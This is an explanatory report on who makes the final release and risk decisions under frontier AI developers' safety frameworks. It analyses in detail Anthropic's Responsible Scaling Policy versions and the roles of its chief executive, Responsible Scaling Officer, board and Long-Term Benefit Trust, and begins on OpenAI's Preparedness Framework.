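# Who makes the final decision under frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

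## What these frameworks are and how to tell who decides under them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or an automated attack on critical infrastructure. The frameworks vary in title and length, but their contents overlap a good deal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that most include tests of what a model can do, protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run), limits on how people may use the model, conditions for halting work, and some account of who in the company is responsible.

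A person or a committee still has to apply these rules to a particular model and decide whether it has become dangerous, whether the protections are good enough and whether to release it. They may have to do this when the test results are ambiguous and the launch date is close. The seven developers that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They give this authority to different people or groups, and the wording that assigns it is easy to misread.

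Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a pause. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic effect. Anthropic commits to maintaining safeguards for models at that level. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and controls on which trusted users may work without the classifiers. Testers inside and outside the company also look for ways around the protections, and security measures protect the model's weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a very similar threshold, under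 which a model reaches the middle of three tiers when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

No test can directly measure whether a model has crossed a threshold like this. Developers run evaluations, which are tests of relevant skills. A poor result can help to rule out a capability, but a strong one does not prove that the model could enable a novice to build a working weapon. OpenAI therefore describes its finding as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule out the possibility. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive.

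OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra is a recent example of this judgement. The company first assessed that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. After gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that it believed the model had reached that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in many strongly defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before. Such a finding is a judgement, so a framework has to give somebody the authority to make it on the company's behalf.

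### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

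All seven developers were among the first sixteen signatories, Google DeepMind through its parent Google. The text they signed, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly demanding on substance. Signatories promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the risk remaining with safeguards in place would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

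The commitments give little detail about who makes that assessment, and "they" refers only to the company. In one paragraph, signatories agree to maintain internal governance frameworks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Signatories do not have to designate a particular officer, hold a board vote or separate the people who build a model from the people who approve it. Each company therefore chose who decides based on its own corporate structure, which partly explains why the arrangements differ so much.

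### Boards, chief executives and advisory groups

In an ordinary company, the board of directors has the highest authority. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and answers for the company as a whole. But the board meets only at intervals, and many directors have other jobs. Between meetings, the chief executive runs the business under authority the board delegates, and delegates parts of that authority to other executives. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise distinguishes the management body "in its supervisory function" from the management body "in its executive function".

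An advisory group is outside this chain. Its members, usually senior staff with technical knowledge, examine the evidence on a model and advise the decision-maker. Unless the company's rules provide otherwise, the decision-maker may go against their advice.

A board that can dismiss its chief executive can in principle stop any release, even if the safety framework doesn't mention directors. Nearly every board has this power, so a reader learns almost nothing about a given company from it. The board's role under a framework depends on whether the framework brings a particular model before the directors, at what point, and with what power to act. Directors who learn of a dangerous model only when its release is announced still have their legal powers, but it is too late to use them on the decision to release it.

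A body called a "board" may not be a board of directors. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", which METR's comparison describes from the company's own text. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. All four are company officers, so this is a management committee. A committee of directors, by contrast, acts for the board of directors. In a group of companies, it also matters which company's directors are meant. OpenAI, for instance, assigns oversight of systemic risk under the European rules to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary.

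### Which document, and which version

Several developers now keep both a voluntary framework and a legal compliance framework, because California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice call for a written framework whose contents the companies did not choose. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It still uses its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

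A developer's legal document and its voluntary policy may cover different risks, so a model could raise a question under one and not the other. The systemic risks in OpenAI's legal document include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory definitions to Anthropic's compliance documents.

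The frameworks also differ in legal force. SB 53 obliges a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, whereas a company that departs from a purely voluntary policy mainly risks its reputation. OpenAI's document with legal force does not itself name who approves a release. Its section on responsibility identifies the OpenAI companies that answer for compliance in the United States and Europe, and refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment governance. Whether this cross-reference brings the appendix under the legal duty is a question for lawyers. METR cautions that a gap in a published policy does not prove non-compliance, since the company may address the point in a separate document.

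The version of a framework matters as much. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* indexes them all. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. A reader relying on version 2.2, which METR's December 2025 comparison quotes, would look for the officer who orders a pause, although the policy no longer commits Anthropic to one.

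OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed more slowly. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it after Astra came near the critical cybersecurity threshold. Because these frameworks change, a reader first needs to check the document's title, version number and effective date, and whether it is voluntary or legal. For a past decision, the relevant version is the one in force on the day the company made it.

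### Separate the decisions

"Who decides?" is really seven questions, and a framework may answer them with different names or leave some of them open.

1. Has the model reached a capability threshold?
2. Are the safeguards adequate?
3. Is the residual risk acceptable?
4. May training continue?
5. May the company's own staff and systems use the model (internal deployment)?
6. May the company release the model to customers or the public?
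7. May the company change the framework?

The person a framework names to approve releases often does not make all the other decisions under it. Who decides whether a model has reached the threshold is especially important, because that finding usually triggers the rest of the procedure. If a team of engineers concludes that a model falls short of the threshold, the committee that would have judged its safeguards may never see it.

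Deciding whether safeguards are adequate and deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable require different kinds of judgement. Testers can investigate the technical question of whether a classifier stops nearly all attempts to extract weapons advice. Whether the attempts that still get through are tolerable, given the model's benefits, is a value judgement, and METR observes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Whoever makes that decision has a great deal of discretion.

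Training and internal deployment come earlier in a model's life and are easy to overlook because nobody outside the company sees them. OpenAI's legal document lists continued development, internal use and deployment separately as things a model "may be approved for", without identifying who approves them. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

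Changing the framework belongs on the list because a company can avoid reaching a threshold by raising it. The rules for this decision can differ widely from those for the others, as they do at Magic, a developer of coding models. If Magic's engineers see evidence that a system has passed the performance thresholds in the company's policy, they must immediately inform the leadership team and the board of directors, but raising the thresholds requires the board's approval, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety.

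### Find the verb

The next thing to check for each of the seven decisions is the verb, because it determines how much authority a person has. *Recommend* gives the least, since whoever receives a recommendation is free to reject it. *Review* is less clear because companies use it both for reading a report and for judging one. Unless the text specifies what a reviewer may do with an unfavourable view, it is safer to assume that review is only advisory.

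The verbs *approve* and *determine* both describe decisions. To approve is to accept or refuse something that other people put forward, so the approver depends on somebody raising the matter. At the South Korean company Naver, for example, a risk management working group chooses which issues go to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions on those issues. To determine is to settle whether something is true, such as whether a model has reached a threshold. The duties that follow may all depend on that determination, even though it can look like a modest technical task.

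The final decision-maker is the person or body whose approval the text requires and whose decision no one else named in the text has to confirm. A reader can identify them by finding the required approval and checking whether anyone else must then consent. If so, the reader repeats the check for that person or body until no further consent is required.

In the EU Code of Practice, to *oversee* systemic risk means to oversee the company's processes and measures for assessing and reducing it. A board can do that without ever ruling on a model, so *oversee* is weaker than it sounds. To *be notified* is only to receive information, which is more useful if it arrives while there is still time to object, such as a week before release.

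The power to *reverse* lets someone overturn a decision that somebody else has made. It is effective when the company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can switch off access, but it has very little effect once the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

The words around the verb also matter. "Will" commits a company, "may" and "aim to" leave it free not to act, and "as appropriate" gives the choice to whoever applies the rule. Some sentences have no actor. In its framework, for example, G42 promises that "An annual external review of the Framework will be conducted", but that sentence does not identify who chooses the reviewer. If a sentence about approval has the same form, the company has not named a decision-maker there.

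### Delegation, appointments, disagreement and silence

Who decides also depends on whether the named decision-maker can delegate the decision. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is unusually exact about this. Its chief executive delegates to its Chief Scientist the final authority to determine whether products are safe, secure and ready for customers. The Chief Scientist therefore makes the final decision, although a chief executive who delegates a power can normally take it back. If a framework says only "the chief executive or a delegate", an outsider can't tell how senior the person who signed was.

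Who appoints the advisers matters because advisers who owe their posts to the decision-maker have a reason to soften bad news. If the board selects a safety group's members and only the board can remove them, the group can be blunter than one the chief executive can dismiss at will. Where the advice goes also matters. If the directors receive the same recommendation as the chief executive, they can see when it is overruled and may expect an explanation.

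If a text names two deciders joined by "and", the natural reading is that both must agree, so either can block a release. The drafters may have meant something weaker, though. One decider may also report to the other and depend on that person for their salary and career, which would make their formal right to refuse weaker than it appears. A careful text would include a rule for deadlock, and the lack of one is worth noting.

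Finally, somebody may fail to decide at all. The rules "no release without the committee's approval" and "the committee may stop a release" give the committee much the same power while it is meeting and alert. If it never meets, the model is held back under the first rule and released under the second. Training and internal use tend to continue even where the text is vague, because they are already under way and ending them takes a decision.

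### Five grades of board involvement

Company texts describe the role of directors in many ways, and comparison needs a common scale. Five grades are enough.

| Grade | What the text gives the board | Can the company go ahead if the board does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | No role in the decision | Yes |
| Informed afterwards | News of the decision once executives have made it | Yes |
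| Informed beforehand | News before the decision takes effect, with no stated power to stop it | Yes |
| Able to reverse | A stated power to halt or overturn the decision | Yes, until the board acts |
| Must approve | A decision that has no effect without the board's consent | No |

Each grade applies to one decision at one company. Magic's directors, for example, must approve raising the thresholds but are only informed when engineers report that a model has passed them. A committee counts as the board only if it is made up of directors, whatever its title. A parent company's board, or a body of trustees outside the board, gets its own entry.

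Some texts promise "board oversight" of the framework but don't require anyone to report particular decisions to the board or give it the power to halt them. A fair grade for these is "informed afterwards", because directors can hardly oversee something they never hear about, and the text gives them no further role. Other texts involve the board only under some condition, which should be included with the grade. Naver's grade, for example, would be "must approve, if the working group raises the issue".

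The scale ranks formal power, which is only loosely related to influence. Directors who hear about a release two weeks before it happens and object loudly may change more than directors who have the power to reverse it but learn of it three months after.

### The method on an invented clause

Suppose that a developer's framework contained the following paragraph, and nothing else about who decides.

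> Before the company releases a model that has reached a capability threshold, the Safety Council will review the evidence and recommend whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Chief Executive, or a delegate, will approve or reject the release. The Risk Committee of the Board will receive a summary each quarter and may direct the company to withdraw a model.

Examining the seven decisions one at a time gives a less reassuring result than the quick summary "the chief executive decides, with board oversight".

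| Decision | Who decides | Board involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Nobody named | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards adequate | Nobody named (the Safety Council recommends) | Not mentioned |
| Residual risk acceptable | Nobody named | Not mentioned |
| Training continues | Nobody named | Not mentioned |
| Internal deployment | Nobody named | Not mentioned |
| Release | Chief executive or a delegate | Able to reverse |
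| Change to the framework | Nobody named | Not mentioned |

The hurried summary is right about one row. The chief executive presumably forms a view on safeguards and residual risk when approving a release, but the clause does not require it, and a chief executive could approve without recording a view on either. The gap in the top row is the most serious because the procedure applies only to a model that has reached a threshold, so whoever decides whether a model has reached one can keep it from the Safety Council, the chief executive and the directors.

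The clause sets no limit on delegation, so the delegate could be an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. It does not specify who appoints the Safety Council. There can be no deadlock, because only one person decides. A chief executive who overrules the Council does not have to give reasons or tell the Risk Committee that the Council advised against release, so the committee may find out only if the quarterly summary happens to include it. If the chief executive never decides, the better reading is that the model stays unreleased, since approval or rejection has to come before release. The wording "no release without approval" would have removed the doubt.

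The Risk Committee is graded "able to reverse" because it can order a withdrawal. However, it may learn of the release almost three months late, and if the company has published the weights by then, the order will achieve little. Small changes in wording would make a large difference. If the committee received the Council's recommendation five days before each release and had the power to halt it, it could act in time. If the clause required the committee's consent to the release, the committee would replace the chief executive as final decision-maker, even if the sentence about the chief executive were left unchanged.

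## Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the final decision together. The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Under the current version (3.4, in force since 8 July 2026), the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board, normally hear about the decision after the two officers have made it. In one situation, the board and the LTBT must also approve it.

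However, the two officers approve a document called a Risk Report, and Anthropic does not produce one for each new model. This causes most of the uncertainty about who decides.

### Approving a Risk Report

A Risk Report is Anthropic's published assessment of the risks its models pose and whether their benefits justify those risks. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public by a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only within Anthropic if the company has determined that they could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

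For each type of threat, the report must estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place and discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a capability threshold. It must also state whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. A single report therefore covers three of the seven decisions (threshold, safeguards and residual risk).

Under section 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's subject-matter experts carry out the assessments and draft the report. The company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It will "usually" consult trusted outsiders too, but it doesn't have to. None of these people has a vote, and the policy does not require a formal recommendation from them.

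The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the RSO for "final review and approval". Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on "any downstream deployment or development plans". Nobody else has to confirm their decision, so ordinarily the two of them jointly make the final decision.

After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they must "promptly" share it with the board and the LTBT, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The feedback lets the directors and trustees see which objections the two officers overrode. But the policy sets no deadline in days, and the officers do not have to wait for a response. On the five-grade scale, the board and the LTBT are both "informed afterwards". They may well hear of a planned release before it happens, but the policy does not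 guarantee it.

At least 200 employees must also receive the report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Before version 3.4 of the policy, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the unredacted text. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously or by name. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of suspected breaches, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic substantiates and that involve a material safety risk. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one director must receive it. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

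### If the two officers disagree

The policy assigns approval to the chief executive "and" the RSO, so either can presumably block a plan by refusing. It has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. It also does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can remove them or whether they report to the chief executive, so an outsider cannot tell how free the RSO is to refuse.

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can. But the policy requires only "a designated member of staff", so a later RSO could be much more junior.

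If the two officers could not agree on a planned release, the better reading of the policy is that the release would lack the approval it needs. A Risk Report, however, mostly covers models already in use, and the policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw them if the officers fail to approve the report. Those models would stay available, although Anthropic would eventually miss the deadline for publishing the report.

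The RSO's duties include making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This lets the RSO settle what a clause means, but it hardly gives the RSO a casting vote on whether a risk is acceptable. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unintended ambiguities by following the judgement of the RSO "or" the chief executive, but the footnote did not specify whose view prevailed if they differed. Version 3.4 has no such footnote.

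### When the board and the LTBT must approve

The exception concerns marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds relatively little risk because other developers' models pose similar risks. Suppose Anthropic found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards were imperfect, but a competitor already offered an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Withholding Anthropic's model might then do little for public safety. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so all of them can release their models while the total risk keeps rising.

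If this kind of analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either can block it by declining or by not acting. The policy does not require the directors' or trustees' consent to any other decision about particular models.

The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is "major". Since the RSO interprets the policy, the RSO probably makes this judgement, despite being one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. The wording allows wide discretion. For example, a report might conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms and mention competitors only as a supporting point, and reasonable people could disagree about how much weight that point carried. After reading the report, the directors and trustees could object that they should have been asked, but the officers would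 already have approved it.

The distinction is easier to miss because the same policy also has a lower trigger. If Anthropic determines that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead "based partly on" marginal risk analysis, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. A report could contain all of this and still need only the two officers' approval, because "partly" is a weaker test than "a major role". Williams and Freund write that the board and the LTBT must approve whenever the decision is "partly based on" such an assessment, which overstates their role.

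The board and the LTBT may also have to vote without an independent opinion. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a Risk Report, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the two bodies and asks for public comments within 30 days of receiving it. The company says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may later require this.

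### Releases between Risk Reports

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and finishes a more capable model a month later. The next report may not be due until 1 September. The policy does not require the company to wait until then to release the model, and it states that Risk Reports will not accompany every release.

In the meantime, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model's risks in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days from that determination to publish, so the model may already have been in use for some time.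 The policy does not name anyone to approve either analysis or make the determinations that trigger them, and it does not require anyone to send the analyses to the board.

The list of the RSO's duties comes closest to an answer. It includes approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments", so between reports the RSO must approve a release if it counts as "relevant". The clause does not mention the chief executive, but it may cover only the RSO's half of a joint approval, with the other half assumed. Read literally, it gives the decision to the RSO, and the chief executive's role comes from running the company. In practice, it is hard to imagine a major release going ahead if the chief executive opposed it.

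In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss its decisions since the previous report to deploy the higher-risk internal models, including how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable. It does not promise a similar review of its public release decisions, although the next report must assess the risks of the released models.

The marginal risk exception is hard to apply here because the board and the LTBT approve Risk Reports. If the case for a release in April depended mainly on what competitors were doing, there might be no report for them to approve. On a cautious reading, Anthropic must prepare one and obtain both approvals before the release, because the exception refers to "a decision to move forward" without limiting it to decisions made alongside a scheduled report. On a more permissive reading, the exception only changes the procedure for Risk Reports. The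 cautious reading better suits the clause's purpose, but the text doesn't settle the question.

### The LTBT's powers over external review

Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the trustees the power to require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. Anthropic now needs their approval for its choice of external reviewers, whereas under version 3.0 it only had to consult them and the board. The trustees also now receive regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

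The first of these has the most practical value because it now lets the trustees obtain an independent opinion well before external review would otherwise be compulsory. Without a request from the LTBT, review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and also leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The threshold for "highly capable" is met only if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there.

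None of this allows the LTBT to halt a release. A request for review does not suspend the officers' decision, and the reviewers may take a month to comment. The trustees' main leverage is over the board, whose majority they elect. An unfavourable review would give them a reason to use that leverage, but it is a slow way to influence a decision about one model.

The briefings may matter more between reports, because they are the only regular way under the policy for either body to learn a coming model's test results before a release. Anthropic commits to briefing the trustees "regularly", without specifying how often, but makes no such commitment to the directors.

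### Who can order a delay

Appendix A of the policy replaces the old commitment to pause with narrower commitments, all of which depend on what competitors are doing.

The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that kind of argument. Anthropic will then delay until it can at least match their overall risk reduction. Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will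 not necessarily delay development or deployment.

Each condition depends on a judgement about other companies' secret work, and the appendix refers only to what "we" have evidence of or believe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The chief executive and the RSO determine development and deployment plans, so presumably they make this judgement and also decide when a lead has ended and a delay can stop. The board and the LTBT have no separate role.

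Anthropic can also pause when no commitment requires it to. It wrote this into version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a clarification of what version 3.0 already allowed. The text now also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix does not cover. The two officers could therefore order a pause without asking the directors, but a director who wanted one could not cite a clause requiring it.

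### Who may change the policy

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. This is the only regular decision on which the board has the final say. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

The board's authority here directly affects individual models. In July 2026, for example, version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated AI research, which also defines a "highly capable" model. Under the revision, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level. The definition determines when the first two delay commitments apply and when external review is required, so revising it can postpone both.

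Under the marginal risk exception, a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk analysis needs the LTBT's approval. The board could remove this veto from the policy after only consulting the trustees, which weakens the LTBT's position. The trustees' protection is that they elect most of the directors who would vote on the change.

The table applies the seven questions to version 3.4. Under the marginal risk exception, the entries for both bodies change from "informed afterwards" to "must approve", though the doubt about releases between reports still applies.

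| Decision | Who decides | Board and LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Chief executive and RSO, in approving a Risk Report; nobody named between reports | Informed afterwards |
| Safeguards adequate | Chief executive and RSO, in approving a Risk Report; nobody named between reports | Informed afterwards |
| Residual risk acceptable | Chief executive and RSO, in approving a Risk Report; nobody named between reports | Informed afterwards |
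| Training continues | Chief executive and RSO for plans that follow from a Risk Report; RSO for other "relevant" decisions | Informed afterwards |
| Internal deployment | As for training | Informed afterwards |
| Release | As for training | Informed afterwards |
| Change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO | Board must approve; LTBT consulted |

### How the board's role has changed since 2023

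In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) relied on rules and named nobody to approve going ahead. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing a degree of dangerous capability with the protections it required. If tests showed a model nearing the next level before that level's protections were ready, Anthropic had to stop training.

Ending such a pause often required a policy update, which the board had to approve after consultation with the LTBT. If further analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before training could continue. If the model was close to the next level, the company first had to define that level in an updated policy and put the protections in place. The RSO also reported to the board and the LTBT each quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy, and Anthropic promised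 to share test results with them promptly.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the fixed tests. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that its best tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the chief executive and the RSO made the "ultimate determination", as they do now, but based it on two kinds of report. A Capability Report contained the case that a model was still far enough below a threshold. If the officers did not accept this case, a Safeguards Report had to show that the stronger protections were in place.

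In both procedures, officers who decided to proceed had to share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". The directors and trustees were therefore "informed beforehand" on the five-grade scale. Under that version, they were entitled to hear while there was time to object, but they could not formally stop a release. The text set no minimum notice, so an email the evening before might have been enough.

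Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed that entitlement. It deleted the words "before moving forward", and the two officers now share their decision "following approval of a Risk Report". The changelog does not explain the change. The new format may be the reason, because a periodic Risk Report, unlike a Capability Report, does not lead up to a particular decision. The change lowered the board and the LTBT by one grade each for ordinary decisions.

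The officers' discretion widened at the same time. Under version 2.2, they judged whether the safeguards met the required standard. If the safeguards fell short, the policy required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further training, although the officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Under version 3.4, they judge the risk and also choose what to do about it. Version 2.2 also gave the RSO some independent powers, such as ordering a full assessment of a model that had not met the usual triggers or limiting further training of one just below a threshold, but version 3.4 does not list either of these.

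A smaller change affects the advice the officers receive. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to criticise the draft report. Version 3.4 requires "comprehensive internal feedback" but no longer specifies that it come from people separate from the drafters.

The rewrite gave the LTBT more power over exceptions made because of competitors. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. That provision was a footnote to the clause on policy changes, which suggests that lowering the safeguards would have required the board's approval but only consultation with the LTBT. Under the current exception, both the board and the LTBT must approve.

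### The reasons for the rewrite and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 that it wanted to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Its main argument for the rewrite was that the overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, a fixed rule is a poor guide because the right decision depends on what competitors are doing at the time. Someone therefore has to weigh the circumstances, and the policy gives that job to the chief executive and the RSO.

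A second argument concerns the incentives of the people who decide. According to Williams and Freund, crossing a higher threshold under the old policy had such serious consequences, possibly including a pause, that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Under version 2.2, the same two officers made that declaration and would have had to deal with the consequences. Now that less follows automatically from the finding, it is easier for them to be candid about it. But this advantage comes from weakening the link between a bad finding and a halt, which was the old policy's main protection.

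Williams and Freund came round to a fairly favourable view of the rewrite. However, they argue that Anthropic could have bound itself to more, for example by requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. They think this would burden the company relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable. They also object that the new arrangements rely largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

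The proposal would remove a weakness of the marginal risk exception. Whether the board must approve a decision now depends on how the two officers justify it, which they have considerable control over. The proposal would instead tie approval to a capability level, a fact about the model that outside testers can at least partly check. Executives would still make the official finding and could avoid board approval by judging a model to be just below the threshold, but they would have to defend that judgement against published test results.

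The April changes answered part of the criticism, because the LTBT can now call for an external review outside the narrow conditions that Williams and Freund criticized. Anthropic has not adopted board approval above a capability level in any version since.

### The separate compliance framework

Anthropic's legal document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). That was less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect.

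Anthropic's announcement of the framework describes how the company assesses risks in tiers, reduces them, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, but it does not name an officer, committee or board role as responsible for the framework. A reader who needs a name for legal purposes has to look in the version of the framework that was in force on the relevant date. The chief executive and the RSO may not fill the same roles there, because the voluntary policy requires their joint approval only for Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them.

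The question matters most for risks that the two documents treat differently. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks or for radiological or nuclear weapons since version 3.0. Anthropic may still discuss those risks in a Risk Report, and the two officers would then approve its conclusions. But if a new model's only worrying ability were hacking, the policy would not require Anthropic to assess it against any threshold, and the rules for handling it would have to come from the compliance framework.

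## OpenAI: the chief executive decides, with an advisory group below and a board committee above

Under OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to accept the remaining risk and release a model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff, first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

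OpenAI has since made agreements with two state attorneys general that allow the SSC to halt a release, and guidelines from September 2026 would allow any one of several senior leaders to stop a training run. The chief executive is still the only person who must approve a release.

### The version in force

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December, so version 2 is still the latest available. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

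Version 2 of OpenAI's framework said in April 2025 that the company had no model with "Critical" capability, the higher of its two thresholds, and that it expected to update the framework again before it had one. OpenAI then placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite. This was hardly a breach, since OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but it had to handle its first Critical model under rules it had meant to replace by then.

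### From the test results to the chief executive

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sends the SAG the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, the SAG also considers a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different form of release.

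The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That one person can approve or reject the recommendation and makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any residual risk and whether a deployment goes ahead. The framework does not limit whom the chief executive may designate, so an executive responsible for the product could approve its release. It also does not require OpenAI to disclose the designation.

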